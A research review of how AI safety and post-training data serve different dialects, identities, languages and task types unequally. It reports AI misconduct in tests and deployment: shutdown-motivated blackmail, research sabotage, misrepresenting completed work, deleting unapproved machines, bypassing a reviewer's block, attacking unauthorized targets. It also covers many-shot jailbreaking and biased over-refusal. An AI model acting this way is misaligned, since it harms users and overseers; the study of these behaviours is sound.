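A model's training data can represent some users who write in English better than others. Lucas and colleagues, for example, found that the safety classifiers they tested were much less accurate on 50 dialects of English than on standard American English.

Research on unequal treatment within English often mixes up how a user writes, who the user claims to be, and which group the request is about. For example, a tenant might use Nigerian English to ask about a rent increase, or might ask in textbook English after mentioning a Nigerian passport. A landlord in Ohio might ask how to deal with Nigerian tenants when raising the rent. A developer's prompts could cover one of these cases well and omit the others, so the model may handle that case properly and mishandle the rest.

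### How a user writes

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran what appears to be the first before-and-after test of how post-training affects models' understanding of English dialects. They compared public versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B from before and after post-training. The models read transcripts of a game in which one person gives clues to a secret word without using forbidden words, and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers kept only games that the players had won, cut each transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the word.

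The pretrained Llama models gave the correct answer about 5% of the time and the pretrained Mistral models about 8%, with a difference of about one point between dialects. Fine-tuning improved Mistral in every dialect, but unequally. In one fine-tuned version, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. In OpenChat 3.5, another fine-tuned version, it rose by 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points respectively. The widest gap between dialects after post-training was 17.1 points. Preference training, which follows fine-tuning, had a much smaller effect.

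The timing suggests that the fine-tuning data caused the gap, but pretraining could still be the underlying cause. When a model fails more than 90% of the time in every dialect, it is hard to detect whether it understands one better than another. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play the game and so revealed an existing weakness in Indian English. The players in each country also held their own conversations, so the clues from some countries may have been harder. Ryan and colleagues used models that others had released, so they could not change one part of the training and measure its effect. Repeating the fine-tuning with Indian English conversations added would help show whether the data caused the gap.

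#### Reward models and African American English

If a reward model scores answers in a dialect inaccurately, it can pass the error on to every model trained with its scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

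All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the text was rewritten in African American English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about 74 of the 1,843 comparisons, and the largest was 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some errors favored an answer over an appropriate refusal, while others favored a refusal over a helpful answer. On a question about a PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but an answer that gave out a number in African American English. On a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another preferred sympathetic advice in mainstream English but a flat refusal in African American English.

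The reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in the dialect, even when the prompt was in the dialect. Training on those scores would push a model to reply in mainstream English. This is easier to defend than the loss of accuracy, because it may suit some users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

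But the rewritten text was somewhat artificial. In a test by the developers of the pronunciation rules, speakers of the dialect rated the output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and the rewritten answers included spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". Reward models might therefore have scored the text lower because of odd spelling rather than dialect. Misspelling the mainstream texts to the same degree would be a useful control. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, mostly tweets, and the preference for mainstream English largely disappeared. Six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American English version, and two showed no clear preference. But those texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so this test is also inconclusive.

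Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models, and suggest that this is part of the cause. Pretraining may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found the dialect in at most 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining collections, partly because automatic quality filters remove it. Annotators who find the dialect crude could add to the problem. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it rules out an external safety filter because it tested the reward models directly.

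A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched the opinions of Americans in a 2017 poll (correlation 0.93). Yet the chat model trained on Starling's scores ranked countries much as the pretrained model it was built from did. Ryan and colleagues infer that such questions rarely came up during training, so Starling's bias didn't influence the chat model. If they are right, the choice of prompts also determines which of a reward model's biases affect the model it trains. Leaving out prompts in African American English would keep a reward model's mistakes on those prompts out of training, but the AI model would then get no direct practice in answering them.

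#### Comparing dialects side by side

Developers increasingly use a model instead of a person to choose between two answers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, although they tested ratings of tweets rather than answers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a human translation into standard American English. Most of Mire and colleagues' human-written pairs came from the same collection. Three chat models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

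When the models rated one tweet at a time, they gave the African American English versions lower scores on positive traits and higher scores on negative ones. The gap on "articulation" was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps usually widened, by an average of about 52% in DeepSeek-V3. The gaps didn't consistently widen in other versions of Llama when the dialects were unlabelled, so the title's claim may not hold for every model. Some of the ratings might also reflect formality, since a tidied-up tweet could fairly count as more "sophisticated", but it is much harder to justify rating a writer's point as less intelligent because of the grammar.

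All three chat models had been through post-training, and Kondapally and colleagues did not test their pretrained versions, so the bias could have come from either pretraining or post-training. To try to remove the bias, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, using tweets shown one at a time. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits on single tweets but widened for eight of the twelve in side-by-side comparisons. Although the training data covered the right dialect and task, the improvement did not reliably extend to a different layout of the question.

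### Who a user says they are

In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías tested writing style separately from stated identity. They gave two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for one-sentence completions. They used the same openings in six versions of the prompt. In three, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, he gave no introduction but wrote the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The sixth used plain American English and no introduction.

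Qwen never refused, so all the results on refusals come from Gemma. Gemma gave 1,743 replies that did not complete the sentence. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the other 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt.

| How the user wrote or introduced himself | Evasive replies | Share of 2,219 |
|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 16 | 0.7% |
| Plain English | 95 | 4.3% |
| African American English | 116 | 5.2% |
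| Introduced as White or Singaporean (average) | 424 | 19.1% |
| Introduced as Black | 630 | 28.4% |

The average comes from the 848 evasive replies left over after subtracting the other rows from the total.

Haq and Saldías stress that sounding Black led to far fewer refusals than saying one is Black, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". The table supports a narrower conclusion, because African American English led to slightly more evasions than plain English, and only Singlish led to fewer, with a rate close to zero. Most of the increase came from introducing oneself at all, since the White and Singaporean men got evasive replies more than four times as often as a user who gave no introduction. Finding out why would require testing an introduction that mentions the job but not the race.

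The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from two introductions that differed by one word. Haq and Saldías estimate that introducing the user as Black instead of White raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. They ran the models on their own computers, so no separate filter could have caused this. They suspect that safety training made Gemma react to identity words. Requests for the full prompt look more like confusion about the task than caution, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why Black users got more of them. The study had no earlier version of Gemma to compare, so it can't show whether the reaction came from pretraining or post-training.

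#### Better service or weaker protection

Fewer refusals could mean that dialect speakers get more help, or that the model protects them less. Haq and Saldías lean towards the view that dialect speakers get franker answers but are also exposed to more hostile content. They measured hostility with a classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is negative about its subject, and they subtracted the Wikipedia original's score from each answer's score. Answers to the dialect and plain-English instructions scored only about 0.02 higher than answers to users who had introduced themselves.

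One of their examples suggests that the extra negativity could be useful. When asked to complete a sentence about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models gave vague answers about "legal trouble" to users who introduced themselves as Black or Singaporean. When the instruction was in dialect, they gave a more negative but also more informative answer, that he had gone to prison.

Refusing harmless requests like these protects nobody, so fewer refusals mean better service. To show weaker protection, a study would need to compare responses to harmful requests in dialect and in plain English, which Haq and Saldías leave to future work. Mire and colleagues' PIN example suggests a problem, but in their sick-dog example, a reward model becomes too cautious in the same dialect.

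#### Personas in 16 models

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that earlier work has overestimated the effect of identity on refusals. They told 16 open models to classify texts, for instance by how offensive they were, while answering as one of 15 kinds of person, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The identity therefore belonged to the character the model played rather than to the user.

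The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Newer Qwen models also almost stopped refusing, but the refusal rate of Google's models rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13.2% for the later Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused when the prompt had no persona.

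Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.3% for a man. The high rate for the white persona suggests that any mention of race can trigger a refusal. The result for the White introduction in Haq and Saldías's experiment is consistent with this. The rate for the disabled persona was in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so it was between 5.6% and 8.3%. The able-bodied persona had the lowest rate, at 4.2%.

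Post-training is the most likely source of these refusals, because models learn to decline requests during it and the refusal rates changed abruptly from one version to the next. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also suspect the models' alignment. They had no access to the prompts behind each version, so they can't say whether a developer removed the problem with better examples or in some other way.

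#### Education and fluency

A model can treat a user worse without refusing to answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models of that time on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, whose education, command of English and country of origin varied.

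Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused these users no more often than anyone else. But all three models answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers. A user's country mattered less. For highly educated users from the United States, China and Iran, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no difference, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

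Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of its replies to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers it gave to other people, saying in one case that the question was too technical for someone from a small village.

These models are more than two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Language models also wrote some of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these caricature the users they describe, which may have exaggerated the results. The experiment is still useful for thinking about causes. The researchers suspect that annotators who lacked expertise rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistakes, and that post-training may have taught Claude to withhold answers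 rather than risk misleading someone. The second explanation fits the withheld answers well. Pretraining is at least as plausible a cause of the lower accuracy, because a model that has learned to continue text will predict more errors after a badly written introduction. The imitations of broken English seem to have the same cause. Testing the pretrained versions would help to separate these explanations, but only Llama's was publicly available.

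People rarely begin a question with their race or schooling, but some chat products remember personal details from earlier conversations. Poole-Dayan et al. and Haq and Saldías both warn that a remembered identity could affect later answers without the user noticing. None of the three experiments on stated identity or personas varied a person's age, so they don't show how models treat older users.

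### Which group a request is about

The pattern changes when a group is the target of a request instead of its author. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay arguing that members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template, which made 32,800 prompts, and sent them to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Refusing was the right response to every prompt, so a higher refusal rate means better protection for the group.

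Groups that face a lot of discrimination generally got more protection. The table shows the groups that the models refused to attack most and least often, and how strongly the response depended on the group. The measure is Cramér's V, which follows from Khorramrouz and Levy's test statistic χ² and the number of prompts N:

V = √(χ² / 2N)

The measure would be 0 if a model treated every group alike and 1 if the group completely determined whether the model complied, complied with a disclaimer or refused.

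| | Gender | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most refused | Transgender men and women | Mexicans | Jews |
| Least refused | Men, women | Americans, Canadians, French | Taoists |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter on | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Muslims had one of the two highest refusal rates among religions in every model. GPT-4o was the only model whose differences between genders were small enough to be chance. A model can therefore treat groups of users almost equally on at least one characteristic.

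When a request combined two groups, such as a nationality and a gender, the models usually refused it about as often as a request about the better protected group alone. For example, they refused requests about transgender Americans more often than requests about Americans in general.

Some of this inequality is defensible, because a hateful essay about Jews may do more harm than one about Taoists. A developer might have intended the difference. It might equally have collected attack prompts from people who wrote about the groups they most often see attacked, and ended up with few examples about Canadians. Annotators who take insults to men less seriously would produce a similar result. Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate the causes, and the models' developers have not published enough about their safety data for anyone else to check.

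When Khorramrouz and Levy switched Gemini's separate filter from off to its most permissive active setting, the overall refusal rate changed little, so the model itself must have produced most of the refusals. But differences between groups were larger for every characteristic they tested when the filter was on. A filter might therefore make treatment less equal without noticeably increasing refusals. This evidence is tentative because they ran each setting only once and their automatic labels often confused full compliance with compliance plus a disclaimer.

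#### Harmless requests about the same groups

The same sensitivity is a disadvantage when requests are harmless. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models pictures of people and asked neutral questions about them. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the questions about any group. Phi-3.5-Vision, from Microsoft, refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people. Refusing to guess someone's character from a photograph can be sensible, but that wouldn't explain why the refusal rate depends on the person's ethnicity. The main test used only ten generated pictures per group, though the gap persisted with real photographs. The large differences between models suggest that their developers trained them on different policies, but Liao and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

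Some people who mention a group are trying to protect it. For example, a moderator might ask a model to rewrite a hateful comment politely. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task with tens of thousands of English texts. Depending on the model and the dataset, 3% to 32% of the replies were refusals or contained unwanted moral advice. Im and colleagues then divided each kind of target's share of the refusals by its share of all the texts. If insults about nationality made up 10% of the texts and 16.3% of the refusals, the ratio would be 1.63.

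That was in fact the average ratio for nationality, the highest of any category. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36. Disability was almost exactly in proportion at 0.99, and gender was below proportion at 0.81. Some of these differences may reflect how toxic the insults were rather than the groups, because the models also refused texts more often when they were more toxic, and the ratios don't adjust for that. The gender category also combines transgender people with men and women, so it could hide the kind of difference Khorramrouz and Levy found.

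Im and colleagues also translated the English texts into Chinese, had the model clean them up in Chinese, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The request was the same and the texts were about equally toxic, so most of the refusals must have depended on the language. The models may have seen far more English examples of refusing hateful text and learned to react to the English words. This could also explain why GPT-5.2 refused sentences about social groups in English but not in Swahili. However, Im and colleagues did not examine any training data, and for the commercial models they tested, a filter tuned to English could have had the same effect.

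## Chat, long documents and tool use

A model can behave well for a user in one kind of task and badly in another. A shop owner might ask a chatbot how to word a refund policy, then paste in a 200-page supplier contract and ask what it allows, then let the model issue refunds through the shop's payment system. In the last task the model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out a job in several steps and uses tools (programs such as a search engine, a mailbox or a command line). If nearly all of a developer's safety data consists of short chats, the model's behaviour with the contract and the payment system depends on how well its training on those chats carries over, as it does in a language with no safety data.

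The risks also change with the task. An agent can do damage after an innocent request, for instance by refunding the wrong customer or deleting a file to clear an error message. Training on examples of refusing to help with bomb-making may not teach it to avoid this kind of damage.

### What Meta added for Llama 3

Llama 3.1 can take prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which leaves room for an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, and then adds a new request. Because models are good at continuing patterns, the model may answer that one too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports adding fine-tuning examples in which the model behaves safely despite such a conversation. Meta says this effectively neutralized attacks with as many as 256 invented exchanges and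 had little or no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

That is a good result for targeted data, but a many-shot attack is unlike ordinary work, such as a lawyer loading a contract. Another of Meta's tests is closer. Meta gave the model a long document containing information that someone could misuse, then asked questions about it. The largest Llama 3 model gave fewer unsafe answers than two unnamed competitors. It refused fewer harmless questions than one of them but more than the other.

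Meta considered tool use hard to make safe because tools vary so much, and its main safety results for tool use cover only search. Its red team, the people who look for failures before release, found that users could talk early versions of the model into harmful tool calls. If a user asked for several tools at once and one of the uses was harmful, the model might call them all. In a separate cybersecurity test, the 405-billion-parameter model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts for its code interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

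#### A safety filter outside English chat

Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta started with English training data and added multilingual and tool-use examples. The table shows how well the classifier labeled answers.

| | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 4.0% | 94.7% |
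| Multilingual | 80.5% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| Tool use | 88.4% | 17.6% | 77.4% |

In other languages, the filter missed 19.5% of unsafe answers, almost three times the English figure of 6.9%, but wrongly flagged safe answers slightly less often. When the model used tools, the filter missed 11.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged safe ones more than four times as often as in English. The main effect was therefore less protection for a Hindi speaker and a less useful model for a developer running an agent. The test sets differ, so harder tool-use items may explain some of this.

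The false alarms would matter more in real use than the last column suggests. If s is the share of answers that are unsafe, R the share of those that the filter catches, and F the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then the share of correct flags is

sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

Meta's figures imply that 35–43% of the test answers were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe in real traffic, about 19% of the filter's flags in English would be correct, but fewer than 5% of its flags on tool use would be. A developer whose agent often stopped for no reason might well switch the filter off.

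In Meta's tests, using the filter on both prompts and answers cut unsafe answers by 86% in English, 77% in German, 71% in Hindi, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. Italian has far more digital text than Hindi, so the supply of text can't explain that order. Over-refusals also rose most in English, by 102%, compared with 29% in Italian. These changes are relative to the model's unfiltered rates in each language, so they don't show where the filtered model was safest.

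### When the safety data was nearly all chat

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models acted as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude 4's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was chats without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chat.

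The experiment most relevant to this explanation changed the setting of the training prompts but not the requests. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on harmful requests with little or no system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's message). In other runs, they kept the user's message but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful and a human user was always present, but mixing in these prompts still made the model improve faster on honeypots, which are tests that plant an opportunity to misbehave.

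The size of the effect is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the change "substantially" reduced misbehaviour, but call the improvement "small but significant" where they present the data. The tool descriptions and the system prompts changed together, so either could have caused the improvement.

Their other experiments complicate the explanation. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

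| Added training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent dilemmas, where the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent dilemmas, where it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the chats worked as well as training on the best agent data, with about 1/28 of the tokens. The agent dilemmas closely resembled the test, whereas the chats involved no tools and the person, not the model, had to decide what to do. This suggests that the training data doesn't have to match the kind of task in the test.

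The quality of the answers mattered most. In the last step of making the chat data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. When this step was left out, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The two datasets had identical prompts, so the large difference in results suggests that the choice of prompts alone doesn't decide how a model behaves.

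The meaning of a good score still depends on which situations the training covered. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the agent dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer safety training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a developer can fix a model's behavior on the task it tests without improving it much for users with other tasks.

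In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt called the AI by a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI characters in stories. Companies that build on someone else's model often give their assistant a new name, and a developer that tests its model only under the original name could miss this misbehavior.

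All of these tests use fictional scenarios, and the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

### Better in chat, worse as an agent

A new version of a model can improve for one kind of user and get worse for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5's last answer from each conversation, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used another model to label the results. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. Answers that broke OpenAI's mental health rules fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, but answers that broke its sexual content rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07%.

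OpenAI repeated the exercise with its own employees' coding agents, using a model to simulate the tools. Here GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, although OpenAI says such actions remained rare. In one case from internal use, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files.

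OpenAI suspects that the model had become more persistent, especially at its highest reasoning settings, so missing safety data may not be the cause. Rewarding an agent for finishing difficult jobs could weaken its training to stop when it lacks permission, a harmful carry-over between tasks. OpenAI ran no experiment to test which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, someone asking ChatGPT for advice probably noticed no change or a slight improvement, while a programmer who left the agent running overnight had more reason to check its work.

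OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better as an agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that the company built after training, so the model could not have trained on them. One starts just after an automatic reviewer has blocked an action during an office task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block 5% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A similar test uses an ordinary obstacle, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 19% of the time.

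A third test gives the model a very hard hacking exercise, with an easier but unauthorized target planted in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps like this, but it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The result is consistent with that training carrying over.

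OpenAI calls its results "some evidence of generalization", which seems about right. The 19% shows that carry-over was incomplete even between similar office tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may have recognized some of the tests. OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading, so comparing the two models can't show how much the choice of post-training prompts contributed.

Written instructions can partly substitute for training. In another set of simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time, but 8.0% of the time when its prompt included a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy lowered Astra's rate only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI's products include the policy by default, so the people most exposed to unwanted outcomes were those whose agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

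Developers now treat it as a separate risk when a model behaves well in one setting and badly in another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives "context-dependent misalignment" its own category. It rates the expected harm from severe undiscovered cases as low, but lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

### Medicine and mental health

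People who talk to a model about suicide or self-harm often need more than one good answer. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tests Claude Fable 5.1 on single messages and on long conversations with a simulated user. It runs these tests both through the API without a system prompt and with the instructions used on Claude.ai, its chat service.

| Suicide and self-harm | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
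|---|---|---|
| Single risky messages answered safely | 99.3% | 100% |
| Harmless messages refused | 0% | 0.45% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the drop to 60%. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being acceptable, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The simulated users also follow tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts, and the graders apply a different standard, so the conversations are probably harder as well as longer. A developer that tested only single messages would have seen almost none of these failures.

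The model's parameters were the same in both columns, so differences in training data can't explain the gap between 60% and 94%. The instructions on Claude.ai accounted for most of it. Anthropic found, for example, that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way to cope, and added a line to the Claude.ai instructions to discourage this. Someone who reaches the same model through a small counselling app gets that protection only if the app's developer writes something similar, as Anthropic recommends. The tests left out some safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, so the 60% may overstate the danger to real API users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor in November.

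OpenAI's published scores have improved much more on clinicians' tasks than on general health questions. HealthBench is a public test of answers to health questions, and HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' tasks. OpenAI adjusts the scores on both for length, because longer answers tend to score higher.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 46.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
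| HealthBench, adjusted | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 63.1 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the score on clinicians' tasks rose by 18.5 points after adjusting for answer length, and by about as much without the adjustment. The score on general health questions rose by 0.6 points with the adjustment and fell by 6.2 without it. Whether the general public now gets better health answers therefore depends on whether the shorter answers left out anything people needed. OpenAI believes the general test is near the point where further differences are mostly noise, so the flat scores don't necessarily mean that it neglected ordinary users. The company doesn't say whether it trained more on clinicians' tasks. The two tests have different questions and marking schemes, so a higher score on one doesn't mean that its users are better served.

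In post-training, OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-6 Astra stricter rules for one group, users under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and emotional dependence on the model. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of difficult conversation that OpenAI tested, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. The rules apply when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, so they could miss a 15-year-old who is misclassified as an adult.

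Anthropic ran its single-message tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but gives one combined figure for all of them. The model answered 99.3% of risky messages about self-harm safely, which limits how badly it could have done in any one language. If each language had an equal share of the messages and every failure were in Hindi, the failure rate for Hindi speakers would be about 5%. An average of 60%, like the one for long conversations, would put no useful limit on the failure rate in any single language.

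## Dividing a limited data budget among groups

Good safety examples cost money, so a developer that buys more of them in one language usually has less to spend on another. An invented example shows how much the best division of the budget depends on the developer's goal.

A developer can afford 10,000 safety examples for two languages. Language A has 90% of the users and language B has 10%. In each language, the unsafe-answer rate is

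20% / (1 + n/1,000)

where n is the number of examples in that language. With no examples, the model answers 20% of harmful requests unsafely. The first 1,000 examples halve that to 10%, but the next 1,000 only lower it to 6.7%.

| Rule | Examples in A / B | Unsafe in A | Unsafe in B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by current use | 9,000 / 1,000 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.80% |
| Lowest average | 8,000 / 2,000 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 2.67% |
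| At most 5% in each language | 7,000 / 3,000 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.75% |
| Equal shares | 5,000 / 5,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.33% |

Shares by current use leave speakers of B with five times the unsafe-answer rate of speakers of A. They aren't even the best choice for the average user. Moving 1,000 examples from A to B raises A's rate by 0.2 points and cuts B's by 3.3, which is enough to lower the average although A has nine times as many users. The average is lowest when one more example would do the same total good in either language:

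0.9 / (1 + n_A/1,000)² = 0.1 / (1 + n_B/1,000)²

The bracket for A must therefore be three times the bracket for B, which gives 8,000 and 2,000 examples.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proved a more general version. They assumed that a group's error depends on the number of its own examples, n_g, and on the total number, n:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^−p + τ_g² n^−q + δ_g

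Here σ_g reflects how much the group needs its own data, τ_g how much it gains from everyone's data, and δ_g the error that no amount of data removes. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, the average error is lowest when the group's share of the data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). When groups differ only in size and p is 1, this means the data share is proportional to the square root of the population share. If four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, each of the two smallest would get 6.4% of the data. Overrepresenting small groups can therefore make sense even when the only goal is to lower the average error.

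Rolf and colleagues also trained classifiers and other predictors on images, book reviews and records about people. Average error changed little as a group's share of the training data varied over a wide middle range, but the error for individual groups could change considerably. If the same is true of chatbots, developers can often improve the model for the worst-served group without making it much worse for everyone else.

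### How carry-over changes the answer

The table assumes that examples in one language don't help in the other. If each example also counted as half an example in the other language, dividing the budget by current use would give A the equivalent of 9,500 examples and B the equivalent of 5,500, with unsafe-answer rates of 1.9% and 3.1%. Dividing it equally would give a rate of 2.4% in both.

The choice of rule now matters much less to speakers of B. Switching from current use to equal shares cut their rate by 6.7 points without carry-over, but cuts it by only 0.7 points with it. A 5% limit has no effect, because every possible division meets it. The average is now lowest, at 1.97%, when B gets no examples, which leaves its speakers with a rate of 3.3%. Minimizing the average can therefore mean giving a small language twice its share of the data or none, depending on the amount of carry-over,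 which the developer has to measure.

Safety training in a few other languages carried over well to Thai in Llama, but only weakly to Swahili in Qwen. How the budget is divided would therefore matter far more to the Swahili speakers than to the Thai speakers.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart in advance. They fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A classifier for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A classifier for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from it. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor poor initial results predicted whether the group would benefit from more data. The distance between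 the groups in the model's hidden states was a better predictor.

That fits the research on languages, where Llama's hidden states for Swahili and English were more alike than Qwen's. Alloula and colleagues studied classifiers and compared only two groups at a time, so their measure may not work for a chatbot in 40 languages. But checking hidden states costs much less than commissioning thousands of examples that turn out to be unnecessary.

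### Current users, potential users and languages

Dividing data by current use has practical advantages. The developer can take prompts from existing traffic, nobody has to decide which groups count, and heavy use is some evidence that people value the service. In the example, the resulting average is only 0.13 points above the lowest possible average.

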